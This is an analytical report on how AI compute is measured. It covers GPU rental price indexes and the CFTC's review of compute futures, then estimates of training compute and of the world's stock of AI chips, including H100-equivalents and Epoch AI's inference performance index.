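*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft from the London index company CF Benchmarks, describes every step of a competing index. Although the company's oversight body had not approved it, the draft shows how much an index depends on choices that a summary leaves out.

The index covers one type of H100, rented on demand from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces. For a server with several chips, CF Benchmarks divides the price by the number of chips. Every hour it then calculates a weighted mean:

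index = Σ (wᵢ × qᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here qᵢ is one quoted price and wᵢ its weight. All quotes start with equal weight, so a marketplace with many listings could dominate. To prevent this, CF Benchmarks caps each provider at 25% of the total weight and spreads any excess over the others in proportion to their number of quotes.

Suppose one marketplace has 60 quotes averaging $1.80, and four neoclouds have 10 quotes each, averaging $2.80. The plain average is $2.20. If the index caps each provider's weight at 25%, the marketplace counts for 25% instead of 60%, and the index is $2.55. Both figures are calculated correctly from the same 100 quotes, and the 35-cent gap comes only from the weighting.

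The cap can also fail because CF Benchmarks applies it once and doesn't check the result. If the five providers have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 quotes, redistributing the largest provider's excess raises the second-largest's share from 20% to 37.5%, well over the limit. Outsiders can find this flaw because the formula is public, but it could go unnoticed for years in an undisclosed one.

CF Benchmarks gets data from 13 of the 15 providers through a single intermediary, Shadeform. If that connection failed for more than 24 hours, only two providers would remain, fewer than the minimum of five, and CF Benchmarks would republish the last value.

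### Differences of definition

Two series from the same company show how much the definition matters. These are SemiAnalysis's H100 figures in dollars per hour:

| Month | Composite | On demand, middle half of prices | One-year contract, middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | 2.81 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
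| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. The composite fell by about 1%, so it did not reflect one of the sharpest price rises the market had seen.

SemiAnalysis's account of on-demand pricing explains much of this. Providers keep prices fixed for long periods, then change them abruptly when too many chips stand idle or none are left. Between changes, demand affects how many chips are in use but not the price. By February 2026 on-demand H100s had sold out, so new customers could not rent them at the posted price.

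It is less clear why the composite stayed so flat, since SemiAnalysis also blends contract prices into it. Either the survey has little weight or some other prices fell. The composite's level is also puzzling. If hyperscalers charged $7.40 and everyone else $2.60, an average of $2.80 would give hyperscalers only 4% of the weight, but SemiAnalysis weights them more heavily than neoclouds. It is probably using cheaper hyperscaler prices, possibly spot prices, since its method favours changing prices over static list prices.

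A single survey can support different price claims depending on which part of its range is quoted. SemiAnalysis wrote that one-year prices had passed $2 by late January, but only the top of its January range, at $2.05, was above $2. The midpoint was under $1.80. A reader who compared the $2 claim with another company's average would find a gap of 20 or 30 cents due entirely to the choice of percentile.

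### Disagreements that definitions don't explain

Compute Desk has published a comparison of its own on-demand series with Silicon Data's. In the comparison, which covers early 2026, Silicon Data's H100 index rose smoothly from about $2.00 to $2.64, while Compute Desk's series jumped from about $3.00 to $3.50 in March. Compute Desk sells a competing index, so it had an incentive to choose a period in which Silicon Data's appeared to lag.

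Still, other sources support parts of the comparison. The unofficial guide, which favours Silicon Data, also shows that company's H100 index barely moving in March, and puts it at $2.64 in late May. As a rough check on the levels, SemiAnalysis's survey found that the middle half of on-demand prices in January ran from $2.20 to $3.00. Silicon Data's index started a little below that range, and Compute Desk's started at the top of it.

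Both series cover on-demand H100s, so the difference between hourly rentals and contracts can't explain the one-dollar gap. Most likely, the two companies sample different providers. Small marketplaces tend to charge less than larger neoclouds, so an index based on the larger ones would start higher. If those neoclouds changed their posted prices at around the same time, the average would jump. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require both companies' provider lists and the prices each provider charged.

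In late May 2026, Silicon Data's and Ornn's price indexes for the same chip diverged. Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64, while Ornn's rose sharply to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, posted a chart of both indexes and said that different data and methods could naturally produce different results. According to the guide, news reports of falling GPU prices had followed Ornn's index.

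The guide takes the smoother line as the more accurate one and suggests that Ornn covers a narrower part of the market. That may be right, but smoothness is weak evidence for it. Silicon Data filters out short-lived distortions, so its line would look much the same whether the spike was an error or a brief shortage in which some customers really paid $3.20. The guide later treats the split as a sign that the shortage was "narrow, not broad-based", which implies that there was one. The number of chips rented at the peak would settle most of the argument, because a handful would suggest noise, while several thousand would mean that Silicon Data's filter had removed a real event.

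The prices at the end of the episode are weak evidence of which index was right. Two indexes can finish a cent apart because both track the same market over longer periods, or because they happened to cross that week.

The indexes differed more on the B200, a Blackwell chip. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 index rose 114%, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 24% in March. If both indexes accurately tracked the same prices, the B200's price would have had to rise another 73% in about the first two weeks of April.

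Ornn's starting value also looks low. SemiAnalysis's composite for the much older H100 was $2.80 in March, so a B200 at $2.31 would have been cheaper to rent. Some of the 114% rise may therefore be a recovery from a few days of unusually low prices or a few unusual trades. By the middle of the year Silicon Data had the B200 at about $5.30, so the companies agreed that the price had ended far above $2.31. SemiAnalysis listed its B200 composite at $3.68 beside an April date, and that spring it described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon.

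Errors also arise when people repeat the figures. Tunguz's post describes the price gap between the B200 and the older H200 as having doubled, from $0.28 to $1.80, but that is more than a sixfold increase.

Silicon Data changed its method in December 2025, when it updated its H100 index and added one for the B200. According to AI CERTs, a certification company and a second-hand source, the update restated past values. If so, a figure copied in mid-2025 may differ from the value the index now shows for the same day, so anyone comparing two companies' price histories needs to know when each was downloaded as well as the date of each price.

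### Exchanges pick different reference prices

Although readers can use several indexes, a futures contract needs a single one for settlement. The buyer of a future fixes a price today for a later month. When that month ends, the exchange compares the fixed price with a published reference price, and one side pays the other the difference.

CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, chose Silicon Data in May, and its contracts follow that firm's neocloud indexes for the H100 and the B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for about a month, and lists contracts for each of the next 36 months. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's main rival, chose Ornn later in May. In July it added plans for futures on a NATIVX index that tracks computing power adjusted for energy use. Markets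 Media's *Nodal Exchange, Compute Desk to Launch Compute Futures* (2026) reported that Nodal Exchange, which specialises in electricity, announced plans in September for contracts on Compute Desk's indexes.

Whom the contract protects depends on the index it uses. Suppose an AI company expects to rent 100 H100s for a month and buys 100 contracts at $2.50. If the reference price ends at $3.00, the company receives 50 cents × 730 hours × 100 chips, or $36,500. This covers the increase in its rent if that rent also rose by 50 cents per chip-hour.

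According to SemiAnalysis's survey, a company that signed a one-year contract for 100 H100s in March 2026 paid about $47,000 a month more than it would have in October 2025. A future on SemiAnalysis's composite index would have lost the company about $3,000 a month over that period instead of offsetting the increase. A lender or neocloud with long contracts needs a reference price for long contracts, while a start-up that rents by the hour needs one for hourly prices. Several indexes can therefore be useful even if all of them are accurate.

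Traders usually prefer the contract that most other traders use, because it is easier to buy and sell. One index may therefore win because its exchange attracted business first, whether or not it measures the market best. Outsiders would then have the "clear winner" that Rice found missing in 2019, and fewer people would have a reason to pay for the other indexes.

The index companies also have business ties to the market they measure. CME's venture arm and the trading firms DRW and Jump have invested in Silicon Data, according to Kutler. DRW's founder, Don Wilson, co-founded Compute Exchange, the marketplace that supplies part of the data for Silicon Data's index. Ornn runs its own compute exchange, its co-founder Wayne Nelms told theCUBE. Compute Desk sells software for completing deals, and SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips to rent.

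Some overlap between publishing a price index and doing business in the market is hard to avoid. Private prices are mostly known only to people who take part in the deals, so an index company with no business in the market would have to rely on posted prices. But a firm that earns money from trading chips could gain from a higher or lower index, and outsiders can't easily check whether that affects its judgement.

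### The American regulator's review

On 19 August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures in the United States, asked the public how it should treat contracts on computing power. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) includes an outside estimate that the world's installed computing power provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

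American exchanges may list only contracts that traders can't readily manipulate. Under CFTC guidance, a contract that pays out in cash should use a reference price that is reliable, commercially acceptable, public and timely, and the underlying market should have enough trading. The CFTC asked whether any price series for computing power meets these criteria, and what it should do if none does.

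In its preliminary view, the CFTC doubted that computing power yet had the interchangeable units, standard terms and trading volume that usually support futures. It said that most prices are set in private deals, that a few large providers have considerable power over them, and that market participants haven't agreed on what the commodity is. The commodity could be an hour on a B200 chip, for example, or a quantity of text that a model processes.

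If a wheat future strays far from the price of wheat, traders can deliver or collect real grain and profit from the difference, which pulls the two prices together. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to pay out in cash, so they would lack this safeguard and rely entirely on an accurate reference price. Ty Greenberg of Caffrey.AI, a compliance company, made the same point in a comment that Kutler quotes, and added that nobody has to report compute deals, so there is no public dataset to build an index from.

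The CFTC was particularly concerned about indexes that use posted prices, because the providers set those prices themselves. It asked what would stop a provider from changing a posted rate, moving chips to or from a marketplace that feeds the index, or timing its deals to affect its value.

CF Benchmarks' draft rules show how a provider might manipulate the index. The company drops a provider if its average price moves more than 33% from its last accepted value or differs by more than 60% from the median provider, and readmits it once its average is back within 30% of the median. A provider with 25% of the weight could raise its prices by 30%, stay within both limits and lift the index by 7.5%. At $2.60 an hour, that is worth about $140 on each contract of the size CME plans, so a provider holding thousands of contracts could make far more than it lost in an hour's rentals. The provider would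 need to hold the higher price only briefly, because CF Benchmarks deliberately doesn't average over several days. Averaging would make manipulation more expensive, but it would also make the index slower to reflect real price changes.

An index of trades could be manipulated in a different way, by someone paying a high price for a few chips on a day with little trading. An index of private deals would be harder to influence from outside, and the deals are costly to fake, but they are also hard to check. The CFTC also asked whether it should allow contracts on data that it can't observe or verify. Posted prices are easy for outsiders to check, but providers can easily change them, so none of these options is obviously safe.

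The exchanges and their partners wanted a faster decision. Wilson called it a mistake to delay the contracts with a long comment period, and argued that Silicon Data's indexes resist manipulation because they draw on many neoclouds rather than a few hyperscalers. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

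CME had planned to start trading AI compute futures on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, described the extra review as normal for a new market. The comment period closed on 20 October, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). The CFTC had received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

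In November, the CFTC extended the review again by at least 60 days, so trading could begin in early 2027 at the earliest. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the CFTC planned further meetings with the companies that compile the indexes. In early December, CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* still described the contracts as pending regulatory review.

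On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk announced futures on its reserved-capacity indexes for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. They trade on PM MTF, a venue that Cyprus's securities regulator supervises under EU rules, and only professional traders who are members can take part. These contracts will provide a forward price for reserved chips while CME's on-demand contracts wait for approval. If both trade, people will be able to compare two sets of expectations about H100 rental prices, though the contracts cover different kinds of rental.

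### The IOSCO principles

Compute Desk describes its indexes as IOSCO-compliant. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of market regulators, published *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* in July 2013 (a benchmark is a reference price). It did so in response to a scandal over Libor, an interest rate calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Some banks had skewed their estimates to profit from contracts tied to the rate. A survey of chip prices would have the same weakness if respondents also held futures on the result.

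The 19 principles cover how an administrator runs a reference price, what data it uses, how it documents its method and how others can hold it to account. Several apply directly to the disputes over chip rentals.

The principles on data require enough data to represent the market, anchored in observable deals between independent parties. They also ask the administrator to set out an order of priority for its inputs, generally with completed deals first, then firm bids and offers, then other information and expert judgement. The administrator doesn't have to use deals alone every day, which matters when deals are scarce. A posted on-demand price is close to a firm offer while the provider has chips to rent, but closer to the provider's opinion once they have sold out.

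Under another principle, the administrator should publish a short explanation with each figure, including the size of the market and the number and volume of deals behind it, where practical. If Ornn and Silicon Data had both published such counts in late May 2026, readers could have judged whether the spike to $3.20 came from a few deals or many.

The principles on method require the administrator to make its rules available in enough detail for users to judge whether the index suits them. The administrator must also explain important changes and have a procedure for consulting users about them. CF Benchmarks' draft includes such a consultation rule and ties it to British law. For Silicon Data's December 2025 update, such a procedure would mean a public record of the old method, the new one and the reason for the change.

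Administrators also have to manage conflicts of interest, keep records, handle complaints and have an independent auditor review how well they follow the rules. But IOSCO doesn't license indexes, so "IOSCO-compliant" in a press release is the company's own claim until someone audits it.

Much of this would also be useful for trackers that traders don't use. Our World in Data changed how it described the chip speeds in its price series without changing the data, and a dated note would have let readers know which description to trust. Publishing the number of observations behind each figure would also help, since a chart doesn't show whether an average comes from three prices or three thousand.

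Under the principles, each administrator chooses what to measure. Two companies could follow all 19 principles and still have reported H100 rental prices of $1.70 and $2.84 in October 2025, because one used one-year contracts and the other used hourly prices from a mix of providers.

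## How much computing power AI uses: training runs and chip stocks

Hardware prices show how much computing power a dollar buys, but not how much AI developers use. Some trackers estimate the computing power used to train single models, and others estimate the combined power of all the AI chips in the world. Developers and chip makers rarely publish these numbers, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates from partial information.

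### Estimating a single training run

If a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can count the operations. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model uses each of its parameters in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as reading the token did. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

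training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 in OpenAI's paper on the model.

Developers now often keep both inputs secret. Counting tokens has also become harder because much of the training of recent models is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. Everything the model writes in those attempts adds to the token count, so the size of the original dataset no longer gives the total.

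The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve over the whole run. Chips often wait for data from memory or each other, and they are idle when a fault stops the run.

At full speed, 4,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, about that of an H100 in FP16, would perform 3.11 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. They would perform 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.24 × 10^25 at 40%.

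These two results lie on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it for those risks and report serious incidents. Both utilisation rates are ordinary. *Estimating Training Compute of Deep Learning Models* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models when there is no better information. So two careful trackers could disagree about whether a model is above the threshold without either making a mistake.

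One method estimates training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, and the other from the number of chips, the days they ran and their assumed utilisation. A wrong guess about utilisation affects only the second estimate. So one group that uses both methods on a model learns more than two groups that both use the second method with the same reported chip count and assumed utilisation.

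### The European counting rules

The European Commission accepts both methods in its 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. A provider may choose its own method as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports.

In the example above, a company that reported 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP could have used as much as 1.21 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. An estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 doesn't settle whether the model is above the threshold. The companies with the largest models passed that range long ago. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold, and no plausible utilisation rate would put it below. The uncertainty matters for smaller developers whose models are just reaching 10^25. If their training compute grows fivefold a year, they cross the range in less than five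 months.

A provider also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It may learn this before training ends, when even the provider can only forecast utilisation.

The guidelines also specify that providers should include in the total any computing that went into the model's abilities before release, so fine-tuning and generating artificial training data count as well as the main run. An outside tracker can often find out roughly how many chips a company used for its main run, but has little chance of finding out how much computing went into artificial data. A tracker's estimate may therefore differ from the company's official figure for the same model because the two cover different work.

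The companies also had an interest in common rules, because without them two companies could train similar models and report compute totals on opposite sides of a legal threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, published its own paper on measuring training compute in 2024, a year before the Commission's guidelines.

### From OpenAI's chart to Epoch AI

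In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012, ending with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. The computing power used in the largest runs had risen more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where the published papers allowed it. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. They used both methods as a check wherever they could, and aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

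An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three would be useless for deciding whether a model has passed a legal threshold, but the error has little effect on a trend. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings. An error of that size in the last model's estimate would change the count by 1.6 doublings, and the doubling time would be between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

The larger problem was the chart's selection of systems. It had few points, and the highest was for a game-playing program that generated its own training data by playing an enormous number of games. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which used 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months after that. They also found that a separate group of very large models emerged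 in late 2015, using 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of their day.

OpenAI's 2018 chart shows the computing power used in training runs growing 11.5-fold a year, while the 2022 estimate is fourfold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies computing power by about 200,000 and the second by about 1,000. Anyone who planned around the 2018 chart would have expected training runs to become unaffordable much sooner than they did.

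Researchers from the University of Aberdeen, MIT, the University of Tübingen and other institutions wrote the 2022 paper. Several had been studying parameter counts or computing power on their own before they pooled their data, and most of the group went on to found Epoch AI, announced in June 2022. Three years earlier, Rice had worried about projects working in-house. These researchers could have run separate small projects, but they built a single public dataset, which now covers more than 3,200 systems.

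The merger removed some duplication, but also some of the checking that separate projects would have done. When OpenAI's chart and the 2022 paper disagreed, readers could ask why. Today nearly everyone who quotes a growth rate for training compute uses Epoch AI's figure.

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also reports on its November dashboard that the training compute of the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at that rate. At OpenAI's 2018 rate, it would have risen more than a millionfold over the same period.

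Epoch AI's 90% interval for current growth in training compute is four- to sixfold a year. The 2022 result was a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, which is the slow end of that interval. The 2022 estimate covered every milestone system after 2010, while the newer one covers only frontier language models.

The most recent part of the trend is hard to check. The same list of findings has Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than eight times as much as Grok 4. The list may be out of date, since it also has an Amazon site built for Anthropic, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, as the largest AI data centre, while the November dashboard has SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million. Or larger runs may have taken place that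 outsiders don't have enough information to estimate. The growth rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because a fitted trend looks the same whether its last points are firm or missing.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Training runs use only part of AI's computing power. Developers also need chips for experiments and for *inference*, which means running finished models for users. To estimate the total, a tracker can list the sites that hold chips or count the chips that companies sell.

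*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a dataset of over 500 large clusters from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, the computing power of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, and their hardware costs doubled every year. A list like this shows which countries host the clusters, but companies rent many of them out remotely, so the users may be elsewhere. It can't give the world total, because companies may have clusters that nobody outside knows about.

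Chip sales come closer than training runs to measuring AI's total computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a dataset of these sales that uses a different method for each chip designer.

| Chip designer | Starting evidence | How Epoch AI gets the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Reported revenue | Divides it by estimated average prices |
| Google | Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, press reports | Divides Google's spending by a modelled cost plus Broadcom's margin |
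| Amazon | Amazon's own figure for its Trainium2 chip | Adds data-centre information and analysts' estimates |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of volumes | Combines them directly |
| Cambricon | Its 2025 annual report | Builds a revenue model around the units reported |

Nvidia matters most because its chips make up over 60% of the world's computing capacity by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into computing and networking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, computing brought in $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this came from hardware and uses Nvidia's statements to investors to split it among chip models. It then divides each model's share by a price to estimate how many were sold.

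Small differences in the assumed price change the estimated number of chips a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, outside China. That is about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. For Blackwell's GB200, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, so the low price gives 27% more chips than the high one for the same revenue.

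### Comparing the count with other estimates

Epoch AI could check its model against figures from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The Hopper result is close, but it is a weaker check than it seems because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to the same disclosure. The Blackwell result is 15% too low, and Epoch AI describes no similar adjustment for Blackwell in its method.

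Epoch AI's one explanation among several is that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Moving about $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would bring Hopper down to 4 million and raise Blackwell to about 2.8 million. That closes the whole gap for Hopper and half of it for Blackwell, and prices that are a little too high could account for the rest. Epoch AI left the difference unresolved. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset is meant for understanding what computing power means for AI progress and society, not for financial analysis. An error of 15% hardly matters for that purpose when the total triples in a year, though it would matter a good deal to an investor valuing Nvidia.

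SemiAnalysis sells its own estimates of chip supply, but they are not fully independent of Epoch AI's, which use SemiAnalysis's prices for the H100 from 2023 to 2025 and for racks of GB200s. SemiAnalysis put the racks at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC, a bank, put them at $36,000, and Epoch AI's range leans towards HSBC's figure. If SemiAnalysis has its prices wrong, both sets of estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction. The overlap is greater for Huawei, because Epoch AI takes its volumes directly from analysts, so agreement with those analysts would not confirm its figures.

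A more independent estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the project's *Compute Forecast* of April 2025, Romeo Dean put the world's AI computing power at about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expected it to grow 2.25-fold a year. His March figure is about a third higher than Epoch AI's stock at that point. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year. Together these imply about 5.7 million at the start of 2025 and, with steady growth, about 7.5 million by the end of March.

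The two estimates nearly agree for the end of 2025. Nine months at Dean's growth rate turns 10 million into 18.4 million, only 8% above Epoch AI's 17.1 million. The totals are close because one estimate starts higher but grows more slowly, so the match doesn't show that the estimates support each other. Dean and Epoch AI may also have counted different chips, since Epoch AI includes only the designers' flagship models. The two estimates are not fully independent, because any such calculation has to rely on Nvidia's published accounts.

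The AI Index's figures almost certainly come from Epoch AI, so they are not a third estimate. Both sources give a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and both attribute over 60% of the total to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon.

Customs records are a better source of independent checks, because two governments record the same shipment. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI found the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Neither country's records would have shown this alone. Sales data wouldn't have shown it either, because they include the smuggled chips as Nvidia sales and only the location is wrong.

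### One stock, several growth rates

Epoch AI gives several growth rates for AI computing power. They are mostly consistent, because some measure the stock of chips (all those sold so far) and others measure the flow (those sold in a given period). The stock grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and threefold in 2025. The flow was 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. On the November dashboard, the quarterly flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

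Suppose the world's stock of computing power at the end of 2024 was 1. If it tripled in 2025, buyers added 2 that year. If that was 2.7 times what they added in 2024, the 2024 addition was 0.74, so about three-quarters of the stock at the end of 2024 was less than a year old. If annual additions then grew 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers would add 5, and the stock would rise from 3 to 8. Its growth would slow from 3-fold to 2.7-fold, closer to the 2.5-fold growth in additions, even though no chip maker had cut its output.

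The leading AI supercomputers also grew 2.5-fold a year, but that figure covers single machines between 2019 and 2025, so it doesn't confirm the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024.

Sales don't show who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many of their customers are AI developers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates what a developer uses from what it owns. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown threefold a year. Both can be true because each dollar buys more computing every year.

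The stock figures also don't account for wear. Epoch AI counts Nvidia chips sold since 2022 to capture most of those still in use, reasoning that chips probably last three to six years. Some of the earliest chips in the count may already have failed or been switched off.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

Adding up an H100, a Google TPU and a Huawei chip requires a common unit, and trackers generally use the *H100-equivalent*. A chip that does twice as much as an H100 counts as two. The conversion depends on what "does" refers to. These are the results for the GPU in Nvidia's GB300, using Nvidia's ratings:

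| Measure | H100 | GB300 | GB300 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in FP32, trillion FLOP/s | 67 | 80 | 1.2 |
| Peak speed in FP8, trillion FLOP/s | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Total processing performance, thousand trillion bit-operations per second | 16 | 60 | 3.8 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 288 | 3.6 |

A million GB300s amount to between 1.2 million and 3.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on which row is used. Most published totals, including those for the world stock, use a ratio close to the one in the 8-bit row, which is reasonable for a total but not very informative about any particular use.

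Measuring in H100-equivalents is still better than counting chips, because it includes gains in power per chip. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The average per chip rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5 as Google moved to more powerful models.

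The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI groups the two in its sales data because Nvidia has never said how many of each it sold. The grouping doesn't affect totals of peak speed, but not knowing the split adds error to any measure that includes memory.

### The Inference Performance Index

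Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is such a measure. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced it on 9 November 2026. Nine days later, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied it to the chip sales data.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while it runs AI agents, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It assumes a typical case in which the agent has already read 262,000 tokens of code, documents and its own earlier steps, and each request adds about 1,000 new ones.

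A chip keeps the intermediate results from processing those 262,000 tokens in a *cache* in memory, so it doesn't have to process the tokens again for every request. It reads the cache each time it writes a token. This takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to hold a large cache for every agent, so the number of agents it can serve depends largely on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory. If memory is the limit, a chip with three times the arithmetic speed and the same memory serves no more agents. Large models run across many chips, so the links between chips can also limit speed.

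One GB300 equals eight H200s by this index but only 2.5 by 8-bit speed. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026 but 50% of its peak computing power, so they provided 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as the rest of the stock. Google's TPU v7 accounted for another 14% of agent capacity.

Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1). Over the same year, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, which is close to the growth in the chip stock implied by the sales figures. The rest of the increase in agent capacity comes from counting the same chips differently.

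It is surprising that memory makes growth look faster. In older data, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory capacity doubled every 4 years and memory speed every 4.1, while computing speed doubled every 2.3, so a measure that depends on memory would be expected to grow more slowly than FLOP/s. But memory has grown faster on recent Nvidia chips, from 80 gigabytes per GPU on the H100 in 2022 to 288 on the GB300 in 2025, a doubling every 1.6 years. Nvidia also began to sell most of its Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72 with fast links between them, and it added circuits for 4-bit numbers.

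Epoch AI tested the calculated index against a real system. A GB300 running Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, achieved about half the throughput the index predicts. Some shortfall was to be expected, because the index leaves out how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently a particular model runs.

Whether the shortfall affects the 4.6-fold growth depends on whether other chips fall short by the same proportion. If every chip reaches half of its predicted throughput, the error cancels out of the growth figure. If H200s came close to their prediction while GB300s reached only half, a GB300 would be worth four H200s instead of eight, and capacity would have grown much less. A test on one chip with one model can't show which case is right. The published interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, so an error in the index itself could lie outside it.

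For an earlier estimate of the world's inference capacity, Epoch AI assumed that the chips were serving Kimi K2.6, another open model. The same chips would have a different capacity with a different model or a shorter context.

Two commercial trackers, SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis, measure similar work on actual machines. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, August 2026) introduced a SemiAnalysis test that ran on systems including the GB300, the B200 and AMD's MI355. SemiAnalysis has published the test's dataset, which cost $3 million and has contexts of more than a million tokens. Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. It reports the result as agents per megawatt, which suits a data-centre owner who is short of power, while Epoch AI's per-chip figure suits someone estimating the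 total computing power of a stock of chips.

These tests cover only systems that somebody has run, but Epoch AI needs a value for every chip in its sales data, including old ones that few people will test. The tests could still correct the index for chips that both cover. Running the same SemiAnalysis test on a GB300 and an H200 would show directly whether the ratio is near eight.

The comparison would need some care because the workloads differ. Chips find at least 95% of the tokens in the cache in SemiAnalysis's test, compared with 99.6% in Epoch AI's assumed workload. At 95%, an agent with 262,000 tokens of context would leave about 13,000 to process afresh instead of 1,000. That much more arithmetic would probably shrink Blackwell's lead, since its lead in arithmetic is the smaller one.

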